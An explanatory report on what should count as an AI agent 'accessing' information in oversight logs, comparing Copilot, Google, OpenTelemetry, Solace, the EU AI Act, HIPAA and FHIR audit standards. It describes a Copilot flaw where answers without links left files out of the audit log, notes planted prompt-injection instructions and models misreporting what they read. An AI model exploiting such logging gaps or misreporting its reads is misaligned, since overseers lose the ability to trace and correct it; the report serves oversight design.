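# What should count as an AI agent accessing information for oversight logs

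## At what points could a log say that an AI agent accessed something?

An access log is a record of who obtained which information, and when. Hospitals, banks and public offices keep these logs so that someone not involved in the work can later check whether a doctor or a clerk opened a record without good reason. The logs are based on the assumption that a person opens a file and reads it. That assumption fits artificial intelligence (AI) agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, poorly. An agent can search thousands of records, fetch a few dozen, pass some of those to a language model and show a person hardly any of them. Each of these steps could count as access.

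Flores Ceballos, Cagigas Villar and López Tejerina (2026), in *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act*, propose recording an auditable event each time an AI agent accesses clinical records. To follow this advice, a hospital would first have to decide which step to record.

### How an agent gets its information

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or send an email by itself. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software that acts on its requests. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

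*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's loop step by step. The software first assembles a list of messages: standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and any stored notes relevant to the task. It passes the list to the model. The model's output may contain a tool call, which is a request for another program to do something such as run a database query or send an email. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the list and passes the longer list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the software reaches its limit on steps. The software, not the model, interacts with the data store, and it also controls how much of each result the model receives.

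A model's context is the input it receives when it produces its next output. The context has a maximum size, and Anthropic notes that models recall information less accurately as it fills up, so engineers try to keep it small. Medical records can fill it quickly. In *EHR-MCP* (2025), a trial of an agent connected to a working hospital's record database, long and repetitive results risked overflowing the context. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about patients at University Medicine Essen, where a single patient's file can run to hundreds of documents.

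Developers usually deal with this through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection and adds the most relevant pieces to the model's context. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* describes the standard method. Software splits the documents into chunks of a few hundred tokens at most (a token is a word or part of one), converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the lists in a database. When a query arrives, the software finds the chunks whose numbers are closest to the query's, often alongside a keyword search. Many systems then use reranking, in which a second model scores the chunks found and the software drops the weaker ones.

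Software can discard most of what it retrieves before passing the rest to the model. In Anthropic's tests, it retrieved 150 chunks and passed on 20. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a diabetes-care system, described in *CDTD-Agent*, that retrieves 20 fragments of textbooks, guidelines and anonymised cases and keeps five. They list among their study's limitations that they could not later reconstruct with certainty which fragments the system had used.

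### From search match to disclosure: one discharge summary

Suppose a hospital has an agent that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. A nurse asks for a summary for patient A. The agent searches an index covering 50,000 patients, writes the summary, shows it to the nurse and emails it to an outside clinic. At some point, a detail from patient B's record gets into the summary.

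| Stage | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Search match | The search finds a record relevant | 40 documents |
| Retrieval | The data store hands a record's content to the agent's software | 12 documents: 10 about A, 1 about B, 1 about C |
| Entry into context | The software places the content in the model's context | 8 documents: 7 about A, 1 about B |
| Use | The content influences what the agent writes or does | 3 documents: 2 about A, 1 about B |
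| Display | A person sees the content, or an answer built from it | The nurse sees the summary, which cites only the 2 documents about A |
| Disclosure | Someone outside the organisation receives the information | The clinic receives the summary, with the detail about B in it |

The example is invented, but hospitals do use AI to draft these letters. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, had clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital compare 292 AI-written summaries with physicians' own and found no difference in total quality scores. That tool has no search step. The record system gives the model only one patient's notes, so B's detail could not have turned up there. The invented agent works from a shared index, which allows what *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical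 Things* calls "cross-patient leakage".

A search match is the weakest form of access among the stages. The search software consulted an index of all 50,000 patients to find 40 documents, so a log that counted this as access would list every patient each time anybody asked for a summary. But a match can itself give the agent information. Anthropic describes agents that hold only file paths, links and saved queries until they need the content, and points out that an agent can already learn a good deal from names, folders and timestamps. A result titled "oncology referral, patient C" reveals something about C even if the agent never fetches the document.

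After retrieval, the agent's software holds the text itself, including C's. Simple agents pass everything they hold to the model, but newer designs often don't. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to other systems) describes an agent that writes a short program to fetch a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows, filter it and return five rows to the model. In another example, an agent's program copies customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers from a spreadsheet into a sales database without any of them entering the model's context. Such filtering is now common. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) announced web search tools that, by default, run code over fetched pages before any of the text reaches the model. An agent can therefore retrieve a record and send it somewhere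 without the model receiving any of it.

In the example, the software dropped four documents before the context stage, including C's. If a reranking model made that cut, it processed C's text, although the model that wrote the summary did not. The context stage is even harder to define in larger agents, which split work among sub-agents that each have their own context. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens exploring and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. A document can therefore enter one context while only a paraphrase reaches the next. When a context grows too long, the software may also replace older messages with a summary or remove old tool results, so the context at the end of a run may not contain everything the model used.

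Use differs from the other stages because no component performs it as a separate operation. Software can record when it hands over a document, but not when the document about B changed a sentence in the summary. Researchers have to estimate that influence afterwards, using methods that have limits.

At the point of display, it seems easier to establish whether the nurse saw the summary than what the nurse saw of the records. The summary cites two documents about A but also contains an uncited detail from B's record. Citations are a poor guide to what a system drew on. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers that AI search systems gave in March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four. For OpenAI's GPT-4o models the gap almost vanished, which Strauss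 and colleagues attributed to logs that seemed to list only the pages cited in the answer. Microsoft's Copilot has had a similar logging failure, in which it could summarise a file without leaving the expected entry in the audit log.

Emailing the clinic is a disclosure, which the agent makes through an ordinary tool call. Disclosure doesn't have to follow display. An agent with permission to send email could have written to the clinic before the nurse opened the draft, or with no nurse involved. Agents can also act on retrieved information in other ways, such as changing a record or booking an appointment, and these actions can do harm even if they disclose nothing.

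When a nurse works without an agent, most of these steps amount to one event. The nurse clicks on a record, the data store sends it, the screen shows it, and the nurse reads it. Retrieval and display happen within a second of each other and involve the same document. A nurse can open a file and look away, or learn something from a list of search results without opening anything. Still, a log line with the user, the record and the time represents the whole sequence reasonably well, and a supervisor can ask the nurse what they did with the information.

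With an agent, separate programs carry out the stages, and each selects documents separately. The 12 documents retrieved, the eight placed in the context and the three that shaped the summary are different sets. A log line that records one set is not enough to determine the others.

### What an oversight log is for

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case much like the discharge summary. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, and drafts and sends an email. The next day the recipient reports that the email contained information it should not have. Somebody then has to establish what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. An organisation keeps an oversight log, a record of an agent's activity, so that someone else can answer such questions later. In the hospital's case, the clinic asks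 why A's letter contains a detail about another patient. An investigator would want to find the document the detail came from, how it reached the letter, and any other patients whose records the agent fetched along the way.

Developers already collect a great deal of data about their agents, mostly to find out why a run failed or cost too much. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes agent logs as records produced by added code while the agent runs. These logs can cover exchanges with the model, tool use and messages between agents, along with timings, token counts and costs. Developers know the system, can usually run it again, and have no reason to suspect the people who built it. Someone reading an oversight log may not know the system, may have only a single past run to examine, and may be checking on the people who operate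 it.

More detail doesn't by itself turn a debugging log into an oversight log. Wang and colleagues warn that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence, and Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. Nobody can tell from that entry whose information the agent obtained. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, also observe that in many deployments the relevant facts are spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, which makes a coherent timeline hard to assemble. Still, debugging and oversight logs can draw on the same records. *LEDGER* (2026) rearranges the records that developers' monitoring tools produce so that a reviewer can trace an agent's conclusion back to the evidence for it.

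The definition of "access" affects whether an oversight log can show that an agent followed a rule. One example rule from Nian and colleagues forbids any outside network call after access to a certain class of data, unless the system sanitises the data first. They prove that if a record lacks a field that such a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the record whether the agent complied, however many events the record holds. Suppose the protected class is patient C's records and the agent sends its email. The agent broke the rule if access means retrieval, but not if it means entry into context.

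### Four candidate definitions

One option is to log access at retrieval, because once the data store has returned a record, the agent's software has a copy and can pass it on, regardless of what the model or any person later receives. For the discharge summary, this log would list 12 documents and name patients A, B and C.

People who would log access when information is displayed argue that privacy concerns what one person learns about another, so the log should record what somebody was able to read. Here the entry would note that the nurse saw the summary. It would mention only A if the hospital built the log to copy the summary's citations, but would also include B if the log traced the text to its sources.

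A third answer is to log information when the agent uses it, on the view that only information that shaped the agent's words or actions can have affected anyone. The log would list three documents, two about A and the one about B, and leave out the five others that the model received and the four that the software discarded.

A log could also record access when information enters an agent's context. This option has no counterpart for a human reader, since no hospital can record what enters a nurse's mind. The software that assembles a model's context can keep an exact copy of the retrieved material the model had to work with. This log would list eight documents and name A and B.

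In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) propose that the software surrounding the model, which they call the harness, make a record whenever a tool's result enters the context. The record would include the source, the tool call that produced the result and a hash of the content, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. The harness would make a separate record when it loads instructions and stored memories. They give this job to the harness because the model may misreport what it read.

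A hospital could record several of these stages at once, but it would still have to choose which one counts as access, because people who ask about access usually want one answer. If patient C asked whether an AI agent had accessed her record, the hospital would have to say yes if access means retrieval, and no under each of the other three definitions.

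## What do agent products and AI logging rules record today?

A hospital that buys an agent usually gets a log with it, and the vendor has already decided which steps it records. Vendors differ in what they record, and their documentation doesn't always explain what they mean by "accessed".

### What Microsoft 365 Copilot lists as accessed

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, can search a company's files and emails to answer a question. Each time someone uses it, the system writes an audit record with the user, the time and the program. The record's AccessedResources field lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot "accessed in response to the user's request", as Microsoft puts it.

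Each item in the list has several subfields. Some give its name, type, address and unique ID, and another gives its sensitivity label, a tag such as "confidential" that an organisation attaches to its documents. The Action subfield records whether Copilot read, created or modified the item, and Status records whether that action succeeded. PolicyDetails covers cases where a company policy blocked or restricted Copilot's access. The last subfield flags items in which the system detected a prompt injection attack, text someone planted to give the model instructions.

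Microsoft does not define "accessed" any further, and the available evidence supports different readings. The list can include items that a policy blocked, so an entry doesn't guarantee that Copilot retrieved the content. That suggests the log records attempts to fetch things. But the same documentation describes the items as accessed "to generate responses", and Microsoft's *MC720180* (2024), a notice to administrators, described them as files that Copilot "used". In the discharge summary example, patient C would appear in a list of retrieved documents but not in a list of used ones.

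The 2024 notice also shows that the file in the log may not be the one the model received. When someone asks Copilot about a recorded meeting, Copilot answers from the transcript, but the audit record links to the video. Before that change, the field was empty for meetings. Office 365 IT Pros' *Better Copilot Audit Records and Copilot Chat Appears in Classic Outlook*, an article on a site for administrators, reports that the field was also empty for questions about videos in Microsoft's Stream player.

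The audit record holds an identifier for each prompt and response, but not their text. An investigator who wants to read the conversation has to look elsewhere, such as in the compliance records that Microsoft keeps in users' mailboxes.

### When the log depended on a link

On July 4, 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the file appearing in the audit record. He was trying to generate audit records because his security training company, Pistachio, was developing a feature that relied on them. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that the file was missing from the record when Copilot's answer didn't include a link to it. A user could cause this deliberately, but it also happened by chance.

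When a person opens a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, the log records a file-access event under that person's name, but when Copilot reads the file for them, the log records a Copilot entry instead. Korman thinks this is correct, because the person never opened the file. But when the Copilot entry omitted the file, there was no file-access event to show that it had been read.

Korman reported the problem immediately, and by July 10 Copilot's behaviour had begun to change. On August 2 Microsoft told him it would release a full fix on August 17 and that he could publish from August 18. It classified the flaw as "important" rather than "critical". It declined to issue a CVE number, the identifier the security industry uses to catalogue vulnerabilities, because customers would get the fix automatically. On a call on August 14, Microsoft told Korman it had no plans to disclose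 the problem. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same flaw about a year earlier.

Repairing a gap in an audit log improves new records but leaves the old ones incomplete, so Microsoft's reason for not issuing a CVE makes less sense here than for a flaw that stops mattering once the vendor repairs it. Korman objects that any organisation that used Copilot before August 18, 2025 may hold records with files missing, and that without a notice it has no reason to suspect them. He mentions American health organisations, some of which rely on Microsoft's log to meet their legal duties, and companies that use such logs as evidence in lawsuits.

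Most of what is known about Microsoft's handling of the report comes from Korman, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* cites only his article. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* provides separate evidence of the fix. Its author asked Copilot for a summary without a link and found the file in the audit record.

That test does not settle what "accessed" means. Copilot retrieved the one document requested, gave it to its model and summarised it, so the document would have appeared in the log under any of those three definitions. A more informative test would use a question for which Copilot fetches many files but uses only a few in its answer, and then check which files the record lists.

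The pattern Korman found suggests that the software built its list at least partly from the links in the finished answer. That is a poor basis for an oversight log, because users can influence the answer and so change a record that is meant to help check their own conduct. They may do this unintentionally, by asking for an answer in plain prose. A log of retrievals avoids this weakness because the data store returns the file before the model starts writing its answer. In the discharge summary case, a log built from links would omit the document about B that caused the complaint.

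A longer list of files also has a legal drawback. Office 365 IT Pros describes the law firm Redgrave's concern that if a log shows Copilot accessed certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand them as potentially relevant, even if Copilot opened them only briefly. A company might therefore prefer to log only the files that shaped an answer, if it could identify them reliably.

### Logging at the data store

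Google's equivalent records come from the services that hold the data. Google (2024) announced that Drive, its file storage service, logs an "item content accessed" event for each file that its assistant, Gemini, accesses to answer a question. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) added a similar event for email messages, which identifies Gemini as the application that acted for the user. Neither event depends on whether the answer links to its sources.

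Google's *Drive log events* also distinguishes several steps that Microsoft's single field runs together:

| Event in the Drive log | What triggers it | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Item search performed | A user searches Drive, directly or through a public programming interface. The event includes the query and information about the results | Search match |
| Item content prefetched | A Google app retrieves content but does not immediately show it to the user | Retrieval |
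| Item content accessed | An app, such as Gemini, accesses a file's content on a user's behalf | Retrieval |
| View | A person views the file | Display |

Prefetching in Google Drive is a useful precedent for agents. When someone previews a file, Drive may also fetch neighbouring files in case the person wants them next. It has then retrieved documents that no one has seen and perhaps no one will. Google logs these retrievals under their own name, separately from views, so an administrator can include or exclude them depending on the question.

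The Drive log does not record everything Gemini reads. Gemini's "accessed" events appear only when it reads content outside the file that the user has open in Drive on the web. Suppose the nurse opens patient B's file there and asks Gemini to summarise it. Drive records that the nurse viewed the file, but not that Gemini read it. This is enough for a patient who wants to know which people saw her record, but less useful to someone tracing how a detail about B got into another patient's letter, because the log does not show that B's file went to a model.

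Gemini has its own log, which could help with this. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists the log's main attributes, which include the user, the application, the time and the kind of action, such as summarising a thread, but not the names of the files that Gemini read. An investigator would have to match the two logs by user and time, and infer that the summary at 10:02 was of the file the nurse had opened at 10:01.

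Drive also cannot record what happens to a document after sending it, so this type of log would list patient C even though the software discarded C's document.

Google recently began separating an agent's actions from its owner's. In Workspace Studio, users can build agents, which Google calls flows, without writing code. Flows could originally draft an email but not send it. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) announced that they could now act without a person completing the last step. A flow still runs with its owner's identity, but the audit events for its actions, such as editing a file or sending an email, now include an identifier for the flow and information about the owner. If the hospital had built its agent this way, the log could show that the agent, not the nurse, sent the letter to the clinic. For now,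 this applies only to newly created flows.

The same announcement describes rules that can stop a flow or require a person to review it, depending on "sourced data, utilized data, and data visibility of the output". These sound much like retrieval, use and display. Google does not define the three terms there or explain how the software distinguishes sourced data from utilised data. But Google lists all three as separate conditions, while the Drive log has only one kind of event for Gemini's reads.

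Companies that build their own agents on Google Cloud get a different log. Google's *Agent Platform audit logging information* lists the operations this log covers. The data-reading category includes searching an index for similar items, retrieving an agent's stored memories and sending a request to a model. An investigator could tell these operations apart by name and reconstruct some of the order of events. But Google leaves this category off by default. Unless a company switches it on, the log will show who created or deleted a collection of documents for its agents, but not whether agents read from that collection. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, Gemini Enterprise works similarly, with one switch for data-access logs and another for prompts and responses.

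### Logging what the model receives

Unlike a data store, the software around a model can observe the model's context. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names and formats for monitoring data so that tools from different companies can work together. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* set out what software should record about an AI system. A span is the record of a single operation, such as one database search or one call to a model.

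OpenTelemetry's conventions record the main stages in separate spans. The span for a retrieval can hold the search query and the documents retrieved, each with an identifier and a relevance score. The span for a model call can hold the messages given to the model, in the order the software sent them. The span for a tool call can hold what the agent asked the tool to do and what the tool returned. OpenTelemetry doesn't call any of these stages "access", so it avoids the ambiguity in Microsoft's field.

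If the hospital switched on all of these fields, the retrieval span would list 12 documents and the messages to the model would contain the text of eight. A reviewer could compare them and find that the software had dropped four documents, including the one about patient C. This might take some effort, since the reviewer would have to match document identifiers to text. The comparison could also fail, because the conventions allow tools to shorten or filter the messages before storing them. If a tool had cut off the end of a long message, a document missing from the record might still have been in the model's context.

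However, all of these fields are optional, and OpenTelemetry advises toolmakers not to record prompts, instructions or outputs unless the customer chooses to. Its reasons are that such content is often sensitive and takes up a lot of space, that regulations may restrict its storage, and that the engineers who monitor a system may have no right to read its users' data. With the default settings, a retrieval span might show when the agent searched the hospital's index but not whose documents it found.

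OpenTelemetry recommends that systems in everyday use that handle sensitive data store the content separately, with its own access controls, and put only a reference to it in the span. This seems better for a hospital than either extreme, because engineers could see how long each step took without reading patients' notes, and an investigator with permission could follow the reference to the text.

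These conventions are also unfinished. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), by the database company Greptime, dates the retrieval span to version 1.40 and reports that the project still classed the AI conventions as "Development" in May 2026. The project moved them to a separate repository in June, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that there was no official release as of August 21. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing tools that use version 1.36 or earlier to keep that format as their default, but those versions predate the retrieval span. A hospital could therefore buy a tool that follows OpenTelemetry's advice and get no standard record of retrievals until somebody changes a setting.

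### Leaving the content out on purpose

Solace sells Agent Mesh, a platform for connecting agents. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* says that tool arguments, prompts and model responses never enter the platform's audit log. When a tool call finishes, the log records the user, agent, tool name, session, duration and any error. It also records logins and whether the system allowed a user to run a tool or delegate work to another agent.

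Solace's reason is that a log that copies sensitive data is itself sensitive. If an agent queries a customer database or personnel file and the log keeps the query and result, everyone who can read the log can read parts of those files. The company would have to protect the log as carefully as the original data. Solace's version can go into the same monitoring system as the company's other technical logs with much less risk.

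For the discharge summary, this log would show that the nurse's agent ran the search tool, the record tool and the email tool, and that each call succeeded, but it would not identify any patient. It closely resembles Nian and colleagues' example of an inadequate log. The hospital could use it to check whether the agent had permission to use the record tool, but not to find out which records the agent obtained. The hospital therefore could not apply any of the four definitions of access to a particular patient.

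The EU's data protection law lets people ask what an organisation holds about them. Solace writes that a company can answer such a request by searching the log for a user ID. This works for the nurse, whose ID is in the entries, but not for patient B, who never used the system.

Excluding tool arguments removes both the text of the records and the identifiers of the records that the agent requested. An investigator could learn a great deal from the identifiers, which reveal much less than the records themselves. A log could keep the identifiers and drop the content, as OpenTelemetry's list of retrieved documents does. Identifiers can still be sensitive, since an entry linking a named patient to a cancer clinic's database discloses something even without any medical text. But hospitals already keep access logs that name patients, and they restrict who can read them.

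### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include AI in some medical devices and AI for certain uses in areas such as hiring and credit scoring. A general office assistant will usually fall outside this category.

The article defines the events to record by their purpose. The log must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or undergo a substantial modification. It must also support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the organisation that uses the system. For most high-risk systems, the article does not specify the events any further. It does not mention retrieval, context or display, and it does not define access to information.

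The article's purposes arguably favour recording at least what the agent retrieved and what entered the model's context. If the hospital's agent were a high-risk system, a leak of B's medical details into A's letter would be a risk to B's rights, and a log with no evidence of how the leak happened would do little to help identify such risks. But the wording also supports a narrower reading. A provider could reply that the article requires events "relevant for" identifying risks, not a full account of their causes, and that a record of the finished letter and the tool calls behind it is enough.

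Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification systems, such as software that compares a face on camera with a database of photographs. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data for which the search led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This is the closest the article comes to specifying which stage to log, and that stage is the search match. The article doesn't require an entry for every person whose photograph the software compared with the face. It also doesn't strictly require the log to name the person the search found, since the "input data" is the image that went into the search.

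That choice suits face recognition, where a match can lead directly to the police stopping someone. It would suit the hospital's agent less well, because the agent did nothing more with most of the documents that matched.

The Act also requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep these logs for at least six months. By default, Microsoft keeps audit records for AI applications made by other companies for 180 days, which is at least one day short of six calendar months. A company that used such an application for a high-risk purpose would need to export the records or otherwise keep them longer.

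The Act relies on technical standards for much of the detail its articles leave out. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for the logging of AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but companies now have more time to prepare. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on July 27, 2026. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. An agent that forms part of a medical device would generally fall under the later date. Hospitals already have to follow older rules on access logs, which regulators and standards bodies wrote with human readers in mind.

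## What do health-record audit standards count as access?

Under the HIPAA Security Rule, the main American rule on the security of health records, an agent can have access to a patient's record without ever retrieving it. The rule, named after the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, applies to hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. Section 164.304 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2013) defines access as "the ability or the means necessary to read, write, modify, or communicate" data or information, or to otherwise use any system resource. J. J. Keller's *164.304 Definitions* (2026), a page for compliance officers, gives the same wording.

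This definition counts permission to read a record as access, whether or not the record is ever read. The hospital's discharge summary agent has an account that can search an index of 50,000 patients, so it has access to all 50,000, even on days when nobody asks for a summary. If patient C asked whether the agent had access to her record, the hospital would have to say yes, as it would to every other patient in the index. A list of the records an account can reach doesn't show what the agent did, but it is still worth keeping because it shows whose records a misbehaving agent could have read through that account.

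The definition also applies only to the Security Rule. It expressly excludes the parts of the regulations on breach notification and privacy, so a hospital can't use it to decide whether retrieving C's document was a reportable breach.

### Does HIPAA require an entry for every document?

Section 164.312(b) of the Security Rule sets out a logging duty without using the word "access". The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rule, says in a newsletter that organisations must have equipment, programs or procedures that "record and examine activity in information systems" holding or using patients' electronic data (HHS, 2017).

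The text of this standard does not require one log entry for each document retrieved, although vendors commonly claim it does. It mentions neither documents nor retrieval, and "activity" could mean a login, a search or a whole agent run. When HHS issued the rule in 2003, it let organisations decide from their own risk analysis how intensive their audit controls should be. HHS wrote, in commentary reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations*, that it was adopting its proposed requirement for mechanisms to record and examine system activity.

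The vendors' best evidence is HHS's statement in the 2017 newsletter that an application's audit trail normally covers the creating, reading, editing and deleting of records with patient data. One entry per document read would fit that description, but HHS was describing usual practice, which developed around people opening one chart at a time. The newsletter also cites the National Institute of Standards and Technology for the point that audit trails cover activity by application processes as well as by users. So a hospital would struggle to justify leaving out an agent's searches on the ground that no person ran them.

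A hospital could still conclude that it needs a log entry for each document. The standard requires the hospital to examine activity as well as record it, and there is little to examine in a log like Solace's, which shows that the record tool ran but not whose record it fetched. But the hospital would reach that conclusion by assessing its own risks, not from the wording of the rule.

The rule is more definite about identity. The same HHS commentary confirms that it requires unique user identification, so that an organisation can track who did what. But the rule defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access, and it is unclear whether a program qualifies. If the hospital lets the agent log in with the nurse's account, the log will show the nurse reading documents about B and C that she neither asked for nor saw.

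### How technical standards separate a search from a read

HIPAA doesn't specify what a log entry must contain, so hospitals and software makers turn to technical standards. The ASTM International standard E2147 covers audit and disclosure logs in health information systems, and ISO 27789 covers audit trails for electronic health records. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), a group of health professionals and software makers, publishes the Audit Trail and Node Authentication (ATNA) profile, which lists the events that systems should report to a central log.

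Newer audit standards build on FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), HL7's standard that programs use to exchange health records. FHIR includes a standard log entry called AuditEvent, and IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* provides templates for filling it in for security and privacy purposes. IHE still uses ATNA to send entries to the log and to search them later.

| Standard | How it separates a search from a read | What an entry contains | Does a patient who appears only in search results get an entry? |
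|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM E2147 | By type of action, such as a query, change, print or copy | Time, patient, user, action and the kind of data | Not clearly settled |
| ISO 27789 | Separate record layouts for access events and query events | Event, time, user, system, and the patient or data concerned | Not clearly required; the entry holds the query |
| ATNA | Separate events for queries and for patient records | Event, time, outcome, participants, reporting system, and the patient or query | Generally no |
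| FHIR AuditEvent | Separate codes for "search" and "read" | Kind of event, time, at least one participant, and the reporting system; the patient and data are optional | Optional |
| BALP | Separate patterns for queries and reads | The AuditEvent fields, plus the patient and the data or query where a patient is involved | Yes |

ATNA generally advises logging a query's parameters but not its results. Results can be very large, and IHE judged their value limited compared with the overhead of logging them. Anyone who needed the results later could rerun the query.

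That reasoning works fairly well for a query like the one in an IHE worked example, where a program requests one patient's observations updated since November 6, 2020 from a server. The query identifies the patient, and the server can run it again, although somebody may have corrected or added observations since the first run.

An agent that searches by meaning is harder to check this way. Its query might be "reasons for stopping blood thinners", which doesn't identify any patient. The same search a month later could return different documents because staff have added notes or the hospital has replaced the model that converts text into numbers. Some search software also gives up a little accuracy for speed, so its results can vary. With only the query text, an investigator couldn't reliably tell whether C's document was among the 40 matches.

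BALP, by contrast, calls for one AuditEvent per patient when a patient query returns results about several patients. If the agent's 40 matches came from 15 patients, the log would gain 15 entries, including one for C. BALP's pattern for these queries also preserves the search request exactly as the program sent it, so that an investigator can detect malicious requests. For an agent, that record might be the only surviving evidence that instructions planted in a document had changed what it searched for.

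A FHIR search normally returns the matching records themselves, so it makes sense to log an entry for everyone in the results. For documents, FHIR can separate matching from retrieval. A search returns a description of each document, with details such as its title, date and patient, and the program then requests the text separately. BALP has a pattern for each step, so an investigator could distinguish a patient whose document title came up in a search from one whose document the agent fetched.

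The entries also record which way the information moved. In a query, IHE identifies the program making the request as the source and the server as the destination, because the search terms go to the server. In a read, IHE reverses these roles because the record goes from the server to the program.

This works only if the agent searches a system that writes these entries. Many agents instead search a separate index built from copies of the documents. The hospital's record system would log the overnight job that made the copies, under the name of an indexing service, but it would not log the agent's search of the index the next morning. If the index also supplied the text, the record system would not log the agent's retrieval of B's document either. The index's developers can follow BALP too, but they have to build in the logging themselves.

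### The discharge summary as FHIR events

FHIR calls every participant in an event an "agent", whether it is a person or a program. An entry can therefore list the AI agent and the nurse separately. If the AI agent passes the nurse's identity along with its request, the entry for the retrieval of B's document could look like this:

| AuditEvent field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type and subtype | A request to a FHIR server; read |
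| Action | R, for read |
| Recorded | The date and time |
| Agent 1 | The discharge summary agent, listed as a device |
| Agent 2 | The nurse, listed as a practitioner and marked as the requestor |
| Agent 3 | The document server |
| Source | The document server, which wrote the entry |
| Entity 1 | The identifier of the document |
| Entity 2 | Patient B |
| Entity 3 | The identifier of the request |

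The request identifier lets an investigator match the server's entry to the same request in the AI agent's own trace. The entry contains none of the document's text, so it avoids much of the risk that led Solace to keep tool arguments out of its log.

The requestor field is harder to fill in because FHIR allows only one initiator for each event. The nurse started the run, but she asked for a summary about A and did not know that the software would fetch a document about B. If the entry marks her as the requestor, a program that checks for staff snooping could flag her. Marking the AI agent instead avoids this, and the nurse would still appear as a participant, but the entry would not show that the agent was acting for her, because AuditEvent has no field for that relationship.

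IHE publishes separate patterns for creating, deleting and searching for records, and for disclosing them outside the organisation. Applied to the whole run, they would produce these entries:

| What happens | Pattern | Participants, apart from the servers | Patients identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent searches the index | Query, one entry per patient found | Agent and nurse | Everyone in the 40 results |
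| The agent fetches 12 documents | Read, 12 entries | Agent and nurse | A in ten, B in one, C in one |
| The software places eight documents in the context | None | | |
| Three documents influence the summary | None | | |
| The agent saves its draft | Create | Agent and nurse | A |
| The nurse opens the draft | Read | Nurse | A |
| The agent emails the clinic | Privacy disclosure, recorded at the source | Agent, nurse and clinic | A |

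The entry for the email identifies only A, because the software files the letter under A. B's medical details went to an outside clinic, but B's name appears only in the entries for the search and the read, so looking for it in the disclosure entries would find nothing. An investigator could see from the search and read entries that the agent had fetched one document about B and one about C, and compare both with the letter. The entries would not show that C's document never reached the model.

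HL7's Provenance record, which describes where a piece of information came from, could fill part of this gap. It can list the sources behind a new document, and it does have a field for the person or organisation on whose behalf somebody acted. The hospital's software could attach a Provenance record to the summary, listing the eight documents that entered the context. The server can write an AuditEvent automatically when it answers a request, but a Provenance record usually comes from the program that created the document, so its accuracy depends on the agent's developers.

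HL7 has been developing a guide called AI Transparency on FHIR, which uses Provenance records and labels to mark health information that an AI system produced or influenced. These would help the doctor who receives the summary see that AI wrote it. But the guide focuses on what AI systems produce, and C's document contributed nothing to the summary.

### What a log entry shows about a human reader

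Logs of human access to health records are less precise than they look. Researchers use these logs to study how clinicians spend their time. Rule, Chiang and Hribar (2020), in *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity*, reviewed 85 such studies. Only 19 validated their results, nine of them by direct observation, and those checks found varying levels of accuracy. The studies also interpreted gaps in activity differently. A doctor who opens a chart and clicks nothing for five minutes may be reading it or may have left the room.

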